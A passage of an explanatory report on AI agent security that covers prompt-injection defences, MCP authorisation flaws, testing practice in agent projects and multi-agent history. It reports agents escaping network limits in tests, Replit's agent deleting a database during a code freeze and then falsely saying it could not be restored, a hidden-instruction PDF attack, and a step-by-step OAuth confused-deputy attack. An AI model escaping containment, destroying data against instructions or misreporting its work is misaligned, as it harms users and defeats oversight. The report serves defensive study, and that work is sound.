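*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that better models reduce the burden on other defences, but argues that they should not be the only defence. Researchers spent years trying to protect image-recognition models from deliberately misleading pictures, and attackers repeatedly got past those defences. The paper predicts that persistent attackers will always get past a model's own separation of instructions from data. This is a conjecture, but the results with trained attackers so far fit it.

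The argument for enforcing rules outside the model also has a weak point. In a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, none of the 949 planted attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. Judged by this test alone, CaMeL reduces the number of tasks completed and prevents no attacks. But the researchers caution that the attacks may have been too weak, and cite a large study in which people who adapted their attacks had some success against every leading model. On present evidence, a robust model may be enough where an occasional failure would do little harm, but rules outside the model seem worth the lost tasks where a single failure could expose a company's secrets.

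Outside rules may fail as models become more capable, because a capable agent can search for weaknesses in its confinement. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in internal tests got around the limits on their network access and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without any outside attacker directing them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that failures of this kind show that the old principles were incompletely enforced, not that containment cannot work. This claim is hard to test, because people can describe almost any breach afterwards as a missed check. The paper concedes that complete enforcement is difficult when it depends on large, general-purpose services. More capable agents will presumably find more gaps, so containment has to improve along with the models.

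### Which lessons were missing, and which did not fit

Engineering knowledge most clearly failed to transfer where the faults could have been prevented without new research. Security engineers had known for decades that a program should not be able to change the rules that restrict it or access files it does not need. The companies building these agents could have hired such engineers, and several already employed them. The eleven attacks do not show whether the developers had never heard of these principles, applied them badly or were in a hurry, though at least one team, Claude Code's, had tried to apply them.

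The SQL remedy did reach agent developers, but it did not work inside a language model. Its quick arrival may even have done harm by leading experienced web developers to expect a complete solution. The remedy became useful again when CaMeL's designers and their successors moved the separation of instructions from data out of the model and into ordinary software.

Least privilege and information-flow control fit narrow agents well. Their aims also apply to general-purpose agents, but developers need new ways to write rules for each task and to track data through a model. Delay in securing general-purpose agents therefore does not show that anyone ignored an available remedy.

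David C warns that prompt injection may cause a wave of breaches like the one from SQL injection, because companies are adding language models to most of their software and may not design for it. OWASP already ranks prompt injection first among the risks for such software, so developers can easily find a warning, but David C writes that even experienced web developers do not understand the flaw well. Defaults have begun to change. Anthropic has made automatic screening of risky actions the default in Claude Code, although the screening relies on classifiers that can make mistakes. A sandbox, which restricts what the agent can reach regardless of the model's output, is still optional.

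## Access control in AI agents: the Model Context Protocol, Replit and Meta

Some failures of AI agents have simpler causes than prompt injection. Access control consists of authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and authorisation, which decides what that person or program may do. Between 2024 and 2026, the Model Context Protocol (a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools), Replit's programming service and Meta's customer support assistant each lacked part of this. In all three cases, the established remedy suited the new system fairly well, and the developers adopted it afterwards or had already planned to.

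### MCP begins without authorisation

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, is a standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data. Without a shared standard, developers who wanted ten AI applications to work with ten services might have to write 100 connections. With MCP, each application needs one client and each service needs one server, for a total of 20 pieces of software. A server might let an agent search customer records, read files or run commands.

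The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, *Base Protocol* (2024), stated that authentication and authorisation were not yet part of the core standard, though developers could devise their own. David Soria Parra, one of MCP's two creators, explained in Stack Overflow's *No need for Ctrl+C when you have MCP* (2026) that MCP servers at first ran only on the user's own computer. A program there already has the user's full access, so a login would have added little.

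This is a good reason for local servers, but it doesn't fully cover the first version, which evidently also let developers put servers online. The project's March 2025 changelog includes the replacement of an earlier method of connecting over the web. Developers who used that earlier method had to work out access control themselves.

The established remedy for online services was OAuth, whose current main version dates from 2012. For example, when a user wants a scheduling application to read her calendar, the application sends her to the calendar service's own login page, where she approves the request. The service sends her browser back to the application with a short-lived code, which the application exchanges for a token that lets it read the calendar. The application never sees her password, and she can later cancel the token.

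MCP's maintainers added OAuth four months after the launch and have revised the rules three times since. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the versions up to November 2025, and the project's July 2026 list of changes covers the newest version.

| Version | Rules on access control |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | None |
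| March 2025 | OAuth for servers reached over the web; applications can register themselves automatically |
| June 2025 | A separate authorisation server issues tokens and the MCP server checks them; each token is valid for one named server |
| November 2025 | Applications preferably identify themselves with a published description instead of registering; they can request extra permissions as a task needs them |
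| July 2026 | Applications must check which authorisation server has answered them, if the answer names it; automatic registration is deprecated |

Authorisation was still optional in the November 2025 version, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), and the July 2026 list does not mention making it compulsory.

### The confused deputy returns

Soria Parra said that OAuth is mostly designed for applications that are registered with a service in advance, whereas MCP's creators wanted any client to be able to connect to any server. Automatic registration solved this mismatch by letting an unknown application register itself and receive an ID immediately, but an attacker's application can do the same.

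The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack that exploits this. Suppose Priya's assistant reaches her online file store through an MCP server. The server identifies itself to the file store with the same fixed ID for every application that uses the server.

1. Priya approves the go-between's access to her files. The file store saves a cookie in her browser to record her consent.
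2. An attacker registers a new application with the go-between and gives the attacker's own web address as the place to send authorisation codes.
3. The attacker sends Priya a link that starts a request from this application, and she clicks on it.
4. The file store recognises the go-between's ID and the cookie, so it does not ask Priya again.
5. The go-between sends a code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can now reach Priya's files.

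The go-between is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, and the guidance uses his term. The guidance's remedy is similar to his in that it ties authority to the particular party making the request. The go-between must keep its own record of which applications each user has approved, and must ask Priya to approve a new one before it contacts the file store. It must show her the application's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the code. The guidance also forbids servers from accepting tokens issued for another service.

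These rules establish which application is acting for which user, but not whether the user wanted a particular action. In SC Media's *After the identity fix*, the engineer Nik Kale gives the example of an agent that reads a PDF with hidden instructions and then changes a customer's email address. The tokens and permissions are all valid, but the user never asked for the change. Better OAuth therefore removes one kind of confused deputy from MCP but does not address prompt injection.

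### What researchers found on public servers

Zhou and colleagues confirmed 7,973 live MCP servers on the public internet. Of these, 40.55% required no authentication to use their tools, 29% required a fixed key or token, and 30.45% used OAuth.

The first figure is probably less alarming than it sounds, because most of the open servers the researchers sampled at random were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one server, which a company had meant for internal use, gave any visitor access to more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

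The researchers then tested 119 of the servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. In 96.6% of them, the flaws included poor checks on applications that registered automatically. Some servers accepted any return address from anyone, which is what the attacker needs in step 2 above. But the researchers tested only servers that offered automatic registration, and they had to exclude 316 servers because of strict corporate access controls, so the sample probably under-represents better-protected servers.

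In a smaller study, *Exposed by Design*, the security researcher Padilla (2026) went further and tried out the servers' tools. He confirmed 640 public servers in July 2026 and tested 414. He found 68 vulnerabilities that he considered worth reporting, including SQL injection, which the *Phrack* article had described more than 27 years earlier. The study's headline figure is that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, but the share open to everyone could be lower, because a server that requires a fixed key also counts as lacking OAuth.

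Padilla also found that 41.6% of the servers he had confirmed in one scan were gone three days later. He takes this as a sign that developers put servers online without a security review. It also suggests that many were short-lived experiments, in which case the average server would poorly represent those that hold valuable data. Neither study shows how often attackers exploit these weaknesses.

### Did the late start help?

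MCP's creators wanted servers to be easy to build. In an April 2025 interview with the podcast Latent Space, they said a developer could get a simple one working in half an hour. They had kept the first authorisation rules small because designers can add a feature to a protocol at any time but can hardly remove one that people depend on. They were also wary of formal standards bodies because they thought slow procedures could hurt a project in such a fast-moving field.

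It is harder to show that the missing rules sped adoption. Theodora Chu, Anthropic's product manager for the protocol, recalled in her talk *MCP* (2025) that for the first few months most people asked why it was needed. Interest grew when Cursor and other programming tools adopted it, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI followed. Many of the early servers ran locally and would not have needed OAuth. Growth also continued after the rules arrived. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported over 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits, four times as many as at the start of the year.

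The protocol's simplicity probably helped, but most of that simplicity came from its local design. The first version could have required authentication only for servers reached over the web, without affecting hobbyists who connected an agent to files on a laptop.

Adding the rules later created extra work, though nobody seems to have measured how much. Chu described the authorisation design as something her team "got wrong initially", and credited people outside Anthropic who understood corporate login systems with correcting it. The June 2025 revision accordingly let a company's existing login system issue the tokens. In their July 2026 announcement, the maintainers reported that developers still spent most of their integration time on authorisation. The project recommended automatic registration in March 2025, preferred another method by November and deprecated automatic registration the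 following July. Developers who followed the original advice now have to change their software, although the old method will keep working for at least a year.

Some of this work was unavoidable. No existing standard let applications and servers from unrelated developers connect as freely as MCP does, so somebody had to extend OAuth, and early experience showed where it fell short. For example, one of the July 2026 changes guards against an attack in which a client confuses two authorisation servers. According to the project's May 2026 preview, this attack is a greater danger in MCP than elsewhere because one client often connects to many servers.

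### Replit's agent deletes a database

Replit is a service where people build and run software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was using it to build a web application with a database of business executives. He had been working with the agent for nine days, according to a Fast Company report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post.

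On 18 July Lemkin wrote on X that the agent had deleted the entire database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent then told him, falsely, that he could not restore it. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the application was a demonstration, though the data was real, and that he lost about 100 hours of work.

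Replit used the same database for previews, testing and live use, according to heise online. People usually describe the incident as an agent deleting a production database, meaning the one that a live application depends on, but Replit had no separate production database to protect. An agent that is building an application needs to create, change and delete test data, so Replit gave it permission to do so, and that permission also covered the live data. The code freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and no software enforced it.

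Keeping development separate from live systems is standard practice in business computing. The international security standard ISO 17799 recommended it in 2000. It also follows from least privilege, since an agent testing a new feature doesn't need to write to live records. A separate test database would have protected live records from Lemkin's agent, just as it protects them from a human programmer who types the wrong command.

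Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on 20 July that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". According to The Stack, his staff had worked over the weekend to start separating development and production databases automatically, and were preparing a staging environment, a copy of the live system for final tests. Replit also improved its restore function and announced a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but not change anything. NDTV reported that Masad offered Lemkin a refund and promised to investigate what had happened. By December 2025, development and production databases ran on different infrastructure, according to Replit's documentation.

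Masad's posts do not explain why the separation was missing. His engineers probably knew about the practice, since they started to introduce it within days. Convenience may have been part of the reason, because many of Replit's customers are not programmers and one database is easier for a beginner to understand than two. But those customers were also the least likely to know to ask for a separate test database, which is a strong argument for providing one by default.

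The separation no longer protects live data when a user asks the agent to correct a mistake in that data, because the agent then needs access to it. Backups and a working restore function matter more in that case, as does a way to make the agent stop before it does anything drastic.

### Meta's assistant gives away accounts

In March 2026 Meta announced an AI support assistant for its apps. According to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta said the assistant could help prevent account takeovers by detecting suspicious combinations of changes, such as a login from a new place followed by a new password.

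Attackers found that they could take over Instagram accounts through requests to the assistant. In one video that Willison (2026) describes, the attacker gives the assistant a target's username, asks it to link a new email address to the account, and promises to supply the code that Instagram sends to that address. The assistant links the address, and the attacker uses it to reset the password.

Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the method spread on Telegram on 31 May and that the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official soon displayed pro-Iranian images. The next day Andy Stone, a Meta vice president, wrote: "This issue has been resolved and we are securing impacted accounts." Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* found no explanation from Meta of how the flaw arose, and reported that attackers could not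 take over accounts protected by two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides the password.

Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* puts the number of stolen accounts at more than 20,000 over roughly six weeks, while Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) puts the number affected at over 34,000. The higher figure may include accounts whose data was exposed but which the attackers did not take over.

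Willison thought that this hardly counted as prompt injection, and he was right. Meta had given the assistant the power to change an account's recovery address, and the assistant used it for whoever asked. The missing step was a check on Meta's own servers, which in outline would look like this:

```
add_recovery_email(account, new_email, requester):
    if requester has not proved that they own account:
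        refuse
    link new_email to account
    send a password reset to new_email
```

Information about the requester has to come from the login system or another trusted source, never from the conversation. An attacker can then write anything to the assistant without affecting the result.

Account recovery makes this check harder because the people who most need recovery have lost their password and cannot log in. They must prove ownership another way, for instance by entering a code sent to the email address or phone number already on the account. The code in the video went to the new address, so entering it proved only that the attacker controlled that address.

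The missing check is an example of complete mediation, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principles. Web developers have had a more specific warning since 2003, when the first OWASP Top 10 ranked broken access control second. Meta's engineers evidently knew the check was needed. According to Stack Overflow, the company later confirmed that a separate part of the system was supposed to verify that the email address belonged to the account, and that this check never ran. As with Claude Code's list of approved commands, the failure was in applying a remedy the designers had already accepted. It is not publicly known why the check did not run or why no test revealed this.

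Stack Overflow's article suggests a broader reason for such gaps. Many organisations never wrote some of their access rules into software because they relied on support workers to notice problems, such as a stranger trying to redirect a celebrity's recovery email. When an agent replaces the worker, the rule is lost and nobody notices. This is plausible, but human support workers also miss such attempts. In 2012 Apple's telephone support let a hacker into the journalist Mat Honan's account after the hacker gave a billing address and the last four digits of a credit card. A check in software would have protected customers from mistakes by both support workers and agents.

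Meta paused the recovery tool but continued its wider rollout of AI. In the same week, it launched an agent that can take payments for businesses and connect to their sales systems. If that agent lacked the check missing from the recovery tool, it could send a refund to the wrong person.

### Asking a human to approve

Developers often respond to failures like these by having the agent ask a person before it does anything risky. This is sensible, but people in other fields have long seen how such requests go wrong.

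Hospital monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate or breathing leaves a set range. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, cited estimates that 85% to 99% of these alarms needed no action from staff. Nurses who hear hundreds of them a day respond more slowly, turn the volume down or switch the alarms off, which is known as alarm fatigue. The commission had received reports of 80 deaths linked to alarms in three and a half years.

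Web browsers have had a similar problem with security warnings. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings shown to users of Chrome and Firefox. Chrome users clicked past 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate, many of which appeared on harmless sites. Firefox users clicked past 33% of the equivalent warnings, and users of both browsers ignored fewer than a quarter of warnings about malicious software and phishing. People pay attention to some warnings, and the design of the warnings and the number of false alarms seem to make a large difference.

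Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of its permission requests, which means they get little practice at refusing. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so this figure alone does not prove that users were careless, and it does not measure how often they approve harmful requests. But if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who approves all of them without reading makes the right choice 999 times and has no reason to change the habit.

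The most promising remedy is for agents to ask for approval less often. Anthropic found in 2025 that running Claude Code in a sandbox cut permission requests by 84% in its internal use, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that could not do harm outside the sandbox. Agents can then ask only about rare actions that are hard to reverse. Stack Overflow's article includes payments, deletions, permission changes and account recovery among these. Kale proposes that the agent draft such actions and that a separate tool carry them out only after checking that the draft is recent and, where necessary, that a person has approved it.

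People also need enough information to decide. When an application installs a local server with one click, MCP's guidance requires it to show the user the exact, full command it will run and let them refuse. Zhou and colleagues found that some online servers' consent pages left out the address where the authorisation code would go, so even a careful user of those pages had no way to spot the attack.

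The protocol's July 2026 version makes it easier for a server to interrupt an action and ask the user a question. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to ask before running a query that would delete data. Such a question might well have saved Lemkin's database, because he had ordered a freeze and would have been startled to see it. It would not have protected the owners of the stolen Instagram accounts if Meta's assistant had asked the person in the chat, who was the attacker. The assistant would have had to send the request for approval to the address already on the account.

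## Testing in open-source AI agent projects

Meta's assistant gave away Instagram accounts because a check its engineers had designed never ran. Developers normally use tests to catch such mistakes before release. Testing is one of the oldest practices in software engineering. Agent developers have adopted much of it, but mainly for the parts of an agent that resemble ordinary software.

### Why one pass proves little

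An ordinary test gives a program a known input and compares the output with the correct one. If a function should turn "3 May 2026" into "2026-05-03", a developer can write the test once and run it automatically after every change to the code. Such a test relies on the same input always producing the same output, so a single failure means something is broken.

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so an agent may handle the same request differently each time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that even with this randomness turned off, small rounding differences remain, partly because servers process requests in batches of varying size. Variation can also be harmless. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* of a home assistant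 whose user says that it is too dark to read. On one run it turns on the lights, and on another it asks whether the user would like the reading lamp on. A test that accepted only one of these would reject a reasonable response.

Suppose an agent books a meeting correctly 90% of the time, and each run is independent. The chance that ten runs all succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so a developer who required ten successes would reject this agent about two times in three. Now suppose an update to the model lowers the success rate to 70%. The developer wants a rule that accepts the original agent and rejects the worse one.

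| Rule for passing | Chance that the 90% agent passes | Chance that the 70% agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 run | 90% | 70% |
| 10 successes in 10 runs | 35% | 3% |
| At least 8 in 10 runs | 93% | 38% |
| At least 80 in 100 runs | Over 99% | Under 2% |

Only the last rule separates the two agents well, and it takes 100 runs instead of one. *AgentAssay* (2026), a testing tool for agents, reduces the number of runs with a sequential test, which stops as soon as the results are clear enough either way. Abraham Wald developed sequential testing in the 1940s for wartime quality control, so the statistics agent developers need are also decades old.

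### What 157 projects had

Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) give the broadest picture of current practice in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*. In May 2026 they searched the code-sharing site GitHub for terms such as "AI agent" and "coding agent", and added projects from published lists and related repositories. They kept projects with at least 100 stars, which users give to mark projects they like. Each project also had to use a language model, include a program that people could run or install, and let the model take actions such as running commands or editing files. This left 157 projects, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Almost half were programming tools, and the rest included personal assistants, research agents and agents that control a web browser.

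Reviewers read each project's documentation, code, settings and tests. They recorded where the agent could act, what limited its actions, what the developers tested, and how an ordinary-looking chain of steps could end in a sensitive action. They had to support every label with something visible in the repository. Software, including a language model, helped find candidates, which people then checked.

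| Kind of test | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional tests of ordinary code | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 | 49.7% |
| Prompt-injection or other adversarial tests | 8 | 5.1% |

Some of the security tests are closely suited to agents. Browser Use, which lets a model operate a web browser, tests that its agent cannot visit forbidden sites, even through a disguised address, and that the software removes passwords from a page before the model reads it. Far fewer projects test how the agent responds to web pages or files containing content meant to redirect it. 97.8% of the projects the researchers judged to need such tests had none.

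Even the eight projects with adversarial tests may not test a model's resistance to attack. One of them, oh-my-claudecode, checks that its software puts the system's instructions before the user's text and rejects file names that contain line breaks. These are useful but conventional tests of string handling, and a model could still follow a malicious instruction in a file with a valid name.

Familiar safeguards were more common than adversarial tests. Of the 148 projects whose agents could run commands on the host computer, 137 (92.6%) had approval controls and 103 (69.6%) had sandboxing. Approval controls here include access tokens that one program must present to another, so fewer than 137 projects ask a human for approval. Of the 155 projects where credentials might leak through the agent's settings, 99 (63.9%) had some way to keep credentials out of logs and tool outputs.

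### Several routes to the same action

A safeguard is of limited use if the agent can get the same result another way. For example, an agent may have to ask its user before running a command that deletes a file. If a plugin can also delete files and the approval check covers only commands, the agent can use the plugin to delete the file without asking. An automatic mode or a connection from another program could create a similar gap. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, which requires a check on every access, applies to all of these cases.

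Dai and colleagues found overlapping routes of this kind in 152 of the 157 projects. Gemini CLI, for instance, can act through commands, file tools, a browser, web requests and MCP servers. HexStrike AI, a security-testing agent, had a route for running commands on the host computer without a login, and the reviewers found no sandbox around it.

The researchers conclude that projects often apply controls unevenly, but they do not report how many of the 152 left a route unprotected. Their counts mostly show whether a project had a type of control at all, so a project with approval prompts on one route out of five would count the same as one with prompts on all five. The conclusion therefore rests on the reviewers' reading of individual projects. The researchers describe the risky paths as candidates for further checking, not confirmed vulnerabilities.

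The study has other limits. A sandbox in the code may not work, or users may turn it off. A company may also have protections on its own servers that never appear in a public repository. The researchers did not measure how often reviewers agreed, because they were developing the categories as they worked. Popular open-source projects may also differ from the agents that companies build for themselves.

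Dai and colleagues recommend that developers attach each control to the action or asset it protects, so that deleting a file, for example, requires approval however the request arrives. They also want each powerful route to have a test that fails if somebody removes the control. The same advice could have helped Slock.it in 2016, when it fixed the order of steps in one of The DAO's functions but not in another with the same fault.

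### Which parts developers test

Hasan and colleagues examined individual tests instead of whole projects. They collected almost 127,000 test functions from 39 frameworks, which provide ready-made code for building agents, and from 439 applications built on those frameworks. They then sampled 759 of these functions and classified each by its method and the part of the agent it tested.

Over 70% of the tests covered predictable parts, such as tools and the code that coordinates a workflow. Fewer than 5% covered the language model's planning, and about 1% covered prompts, the written instructions that developers give the model. Rewording a prompt can change an agent's behaviour as much as changing its code, so developers who don't test prompts may not notice a problem until users complain.

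Eight of the ten testing methods in the sample came from older software or machine learning. Developers adapted to variable output mainly by loosening familiar checks, for example by testing whether a reply contains a certain item instead of whether it matches a whole sentence. They rarely used tools designed for variable output. DeepEval, which can have a second language model grade a reply, appeared in 1.1% of the application tests and none of the framework tests. The researchers suggest that developers may not know about such tools, but did not ask them. Cost could also be a reason, since calling a model costs money and ordinary tests are almost free to run.

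Hasan and colleagues' selection process also suggests that conventional tests are less common outside popular projects. Before the final selection step, they had 1,144 active applications, with no minimum number of stars. Only 439 of these (38%) had at least two test files with standard names. Some of the other 705 may have named their tests differently, but 38% is far below the 87.3% that Dai and colleagues found.

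Concentrating on predictable code would be sensible if developers tested it well, but a study of ten popular agents suggests they don't. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how thoroughly the agents' tests covered the harness, the ordinary software around the model. They focused particularly on code that handles the model's output, such as code that reads a requested action and decides whether to allow it. On average, the tests ran only 44% of the lines in this code. The researchers then planted small faults in it, such as a reversed condition, and the tests caught about a third of them.

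All ten projects already replaced the model with fake replies in many of their tests, so the model's unpredictability does not excuse these gaps. A fake reply is the same every time, which restores the usual assumption that the same input gives the same output. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends this approach for applying established testing methods to agents, although its evidence is case studies without measurements.

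Some developers test their agents well. The tests of Kimi Code, a programming agent, ran 93% of the relevant lines and caught 71% of the planted faults. Its developers wrote reusable tools that produce realistic fake replies and whole sequences of actions, so each new test needed little preparation. OpenClaw, a much larger project, also had many fake replies, but its developers organised them less systematically, and its tests caught 53% of the planted faults.

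Xiong and colleagues then built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for this code and tells the model how the parts of an agent fit together. It found 122 bugs in the current versions of the agents, 88 of them previously unknown. It also detected 43 of 250 bugs from the projects' past, while the best general-purpose test generator detected two. Established methods evidently still work on agents if somebody adapts them, although HarnessTester missed most of the past bugs.

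### Testing inside companies

Public repositories reveal little about banks, insurers and other companies that keep their agents private. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in use or on trial, and interviewed 20 teams. Of the 31 survey respondents who answered a question about evaluation, 74% had people check the agent's output and 52% used another model to judge it. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of tasks with known answers and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions.

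This is partly because some agents' work is harder to check. Tests can check a programming agent's code, but a mistake by an AI agent that handles insurance may come to light only when a claim causes a loss. Many teams also made failures less harmful by limiting what agents could do. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a human intervened, and some agents could read data but not change it. The interviewed teams prioritized correctness over security, which they expected such restrictions to provide. The respondents came largely from the researchers' own networks and events. They answered in 2025, and companies may have given agents more freedom since.

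### Measuring reliability

Engineers in other fields have long distinguished between how well a machine can perform and how dependably it does so. Rabanser and colleagues reviewed practice in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control, and derived four qualities to measure in agents: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety.

Two agents that both complete 90% of their tasks on average can differ greatly in consistency. Agent A might always complete the same nine tasks out of ten and always fail the tenth, while Agent B has a 90% chance of completing any task. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate on that task. The score is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Agent A scores 1 on every task, and Agent B scores 0.64. Agent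 A's users can learn to do the tenth task themselves, but Agent B's users have to check everything because any task could fail.

The researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. Accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The agents coped well with simulated tool failures, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request. Newer models were better at judging how likely they were to have succeeded, and they broke fewer rules. One benchmark had only 26 usable tasks. Companies have since released stronger models, so the size of the gap between accuracy and reliability may have changed.

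Rabanser and colleagues also point out that how reliable an agent must be depends on its role. An agent that unpredictably fails on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

Specialists in industrial reliability are now adapting their methods too. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend reporting how often an agent succeeds in every one of several attempts, and treat test results as valid only for the exact model, prompt and tools that produced them. Developers already have trouble when the software their agents depend on changes. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 8,710 developer discussions and found that incompatible versions of frameworks and other software affected more than 23% of projects. Some companies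 in the 2025 interviews kept old models running because newer ones broke their agents.

Pan, Hong and Xie add that a count of failures means little without a count of opportunities to fail. California's records of self-driving cars, for example, include miles driven as well as the number of times a car left autonomous mode. Reports of agent failures rarely include an equivalent of miles driven, such as hours of work or the number of tool calls.

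### Can benchmarks replace tests?

A developer might say that agents are already evaluated extensively on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a way to judge success. A benchmark runs the real model, so it can reveal bad plans and misunderstood requests that a test with fake model replies would miss.

Benchmarks can serve as regression tests, which developers repeat after each change to see whether anything has got worse. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) treated each benchmark task as a test and adapted older methods for choosing which tests to run. They used one method from the 1980s, which sorts tasks into categories and picks some from each, to choose 100 of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Running GPT-5.2 Codex on those 100 tasks cost $47 instead of $225 and estimated its success rate on the full set to within 0.8 percentage points.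 Having a language model pick the tasks that looked hardest worked better for finding failures quickly. Of those tasks, 53% exposed a failure, compared with 27% of tasks chosen at random.

Developers cannot tell from a success rate which part of an agent failed, and benchmarks can be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues could use only 26 of the 50 tasks in one benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. A language model used as a grader may also change its verdict when it judges the same result again. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026) describes checking for this by having graders judge the same saved results five times.

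Above all, a benchmark of completed tasks seldom checks what an agent must never do. Replit's agent could have scored well on building applications even though its test and live data shared one database. Ruling out rare disasters by repeated trials also takes many runs. To be 95% confident that an agent attempts a forbidden deletion less than once in 1,000 runs, a developer would need about 3,000 runs without an attempt, and would have to repeat them after each change of model. If ordinary software enforces the rule, the developer can instead send it a fake deletion request and confirm that it blocks the request. This takes one conventional test for each route such a request could take.

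## Multi-agent systems research and language-model agents

Some developers divide a task among several AI agents, so that one plans a piece of software, another writes it and a third tests it. The agents then need a way to decide who does what and to report when something goes wrong. Computer scientists began studying these problems in the 1980s, and by the mid-1990s this work had become a research field called multi-agent systems. Several researchers in the field now complain that developers of AI agents are repeating its work.

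### Messages that state their purpose

Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings gave the field its standard definition of an agent in 1995. As Botti (2025) explains in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, an agent in this sense is a computer system that acts flexibly and without direct human control to meet the objectives its designers gave it. It responds to changes, takes the initiative and interacts with other agents. It does not have to contain a language model, and the agents of the 1990s mostly followed rules and plans that programmers had written.

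Agents from different organisations needed a common language. A US defence research programme that started around 1990 produced one called KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language). The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), which began issuing standards in 1996, later published a similar language, FIPA-ACL. In both, every message has a type that indicates its purpose, such as *inform*, *request*, *agree* or *propose*. The idea came from the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who studied how people use words to perform actions, such as promising, as well as to describe things.

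A message's type does not specify what the words in its content mean, so FIPA-ACL has a field for naming an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines terms such as "product" and "price" and how they relate.

### Assigning a job with the contract net

In 1980, Reid Smith published the contract net protocol, one of the field's best-known methods for assigning work. FIPA later standardised a version of it. Suppose a coordinator needs to get a parcel to a museum by 3 p.m., and three vans each have a software agent.

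1. The coordinator sends all three a call for proposals, which describes the job and asks for replies by 10:05.
2. Van A proposes to deliver at 2:40 and Van B at 1:30. Van C refuses because it is full.
3. At 10:05 the coordinator accepts B's proposal and rejects A's.
4. B delivers the parcel and reports this. If B breaks down, it reports a failure instead, and the coordinator calls for proposals again.

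In simplified form, the first message looks like this, where `cfp` stands for "call for proposals":

```
(cfp
  :sender           coordinator
  :receiver         van-A, van-B, van-C
  :content          deliver parcel 17 to the museum by 15:00
  :ontology         city-deliveries
  :protocol         contract-net
  :reply-by         10:05
  :conversation-id  parcel-17)
```

If the agents use free text instead, the coordinator might ask whether anyone could take parcel 17 this afternoon. A replies that it would be happy to help, B says it could probably manage by two o'clock, and the coordinator thanks them both. Both vans may then set out, or each may leave the job to the other. In the contract net, a van sets out only after it receives an acceptance, and ordinary software can block a second acceptance for the same parcel.

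If the vans belong to different companies, the contract net does not stop B from exaggerating its costs to get a higher price. Researchers therefore borrowed methods from economics such as the second-price auction, in which the lowest bidder wins the job but is paid the amount of the second-lowest bid. Suppose the job costs B €25 and A bids €40. If B bids €25, it wins and receives €40. If it bid €35, it would still receive €40, and if it bid €45, it would lose the job, so B gains nothing by exaggerating.

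### The complaint

Botti argues that "agentic AI" is mostly a new name for the older field of multi-agent systems, and that developers who don't know its literature may repeat its mistakes. Much of his article is about terminology. He also thinks agents that instruct each other in free text are fine for a prototype, but that developers of more complex systems may rediscover the need for structured messages.

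La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* that many so-called multi-agent systems are really a central program that calls several models in a fixed order. In a true multi-agent system, agents act independently, so one may receive new data before it has finished processing the last batch, and designers have to plan for this. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 works on language-model agents that explicitly modelled or discussed this kind of timing, at a time when one public list of such research had more than 1,400 articles.

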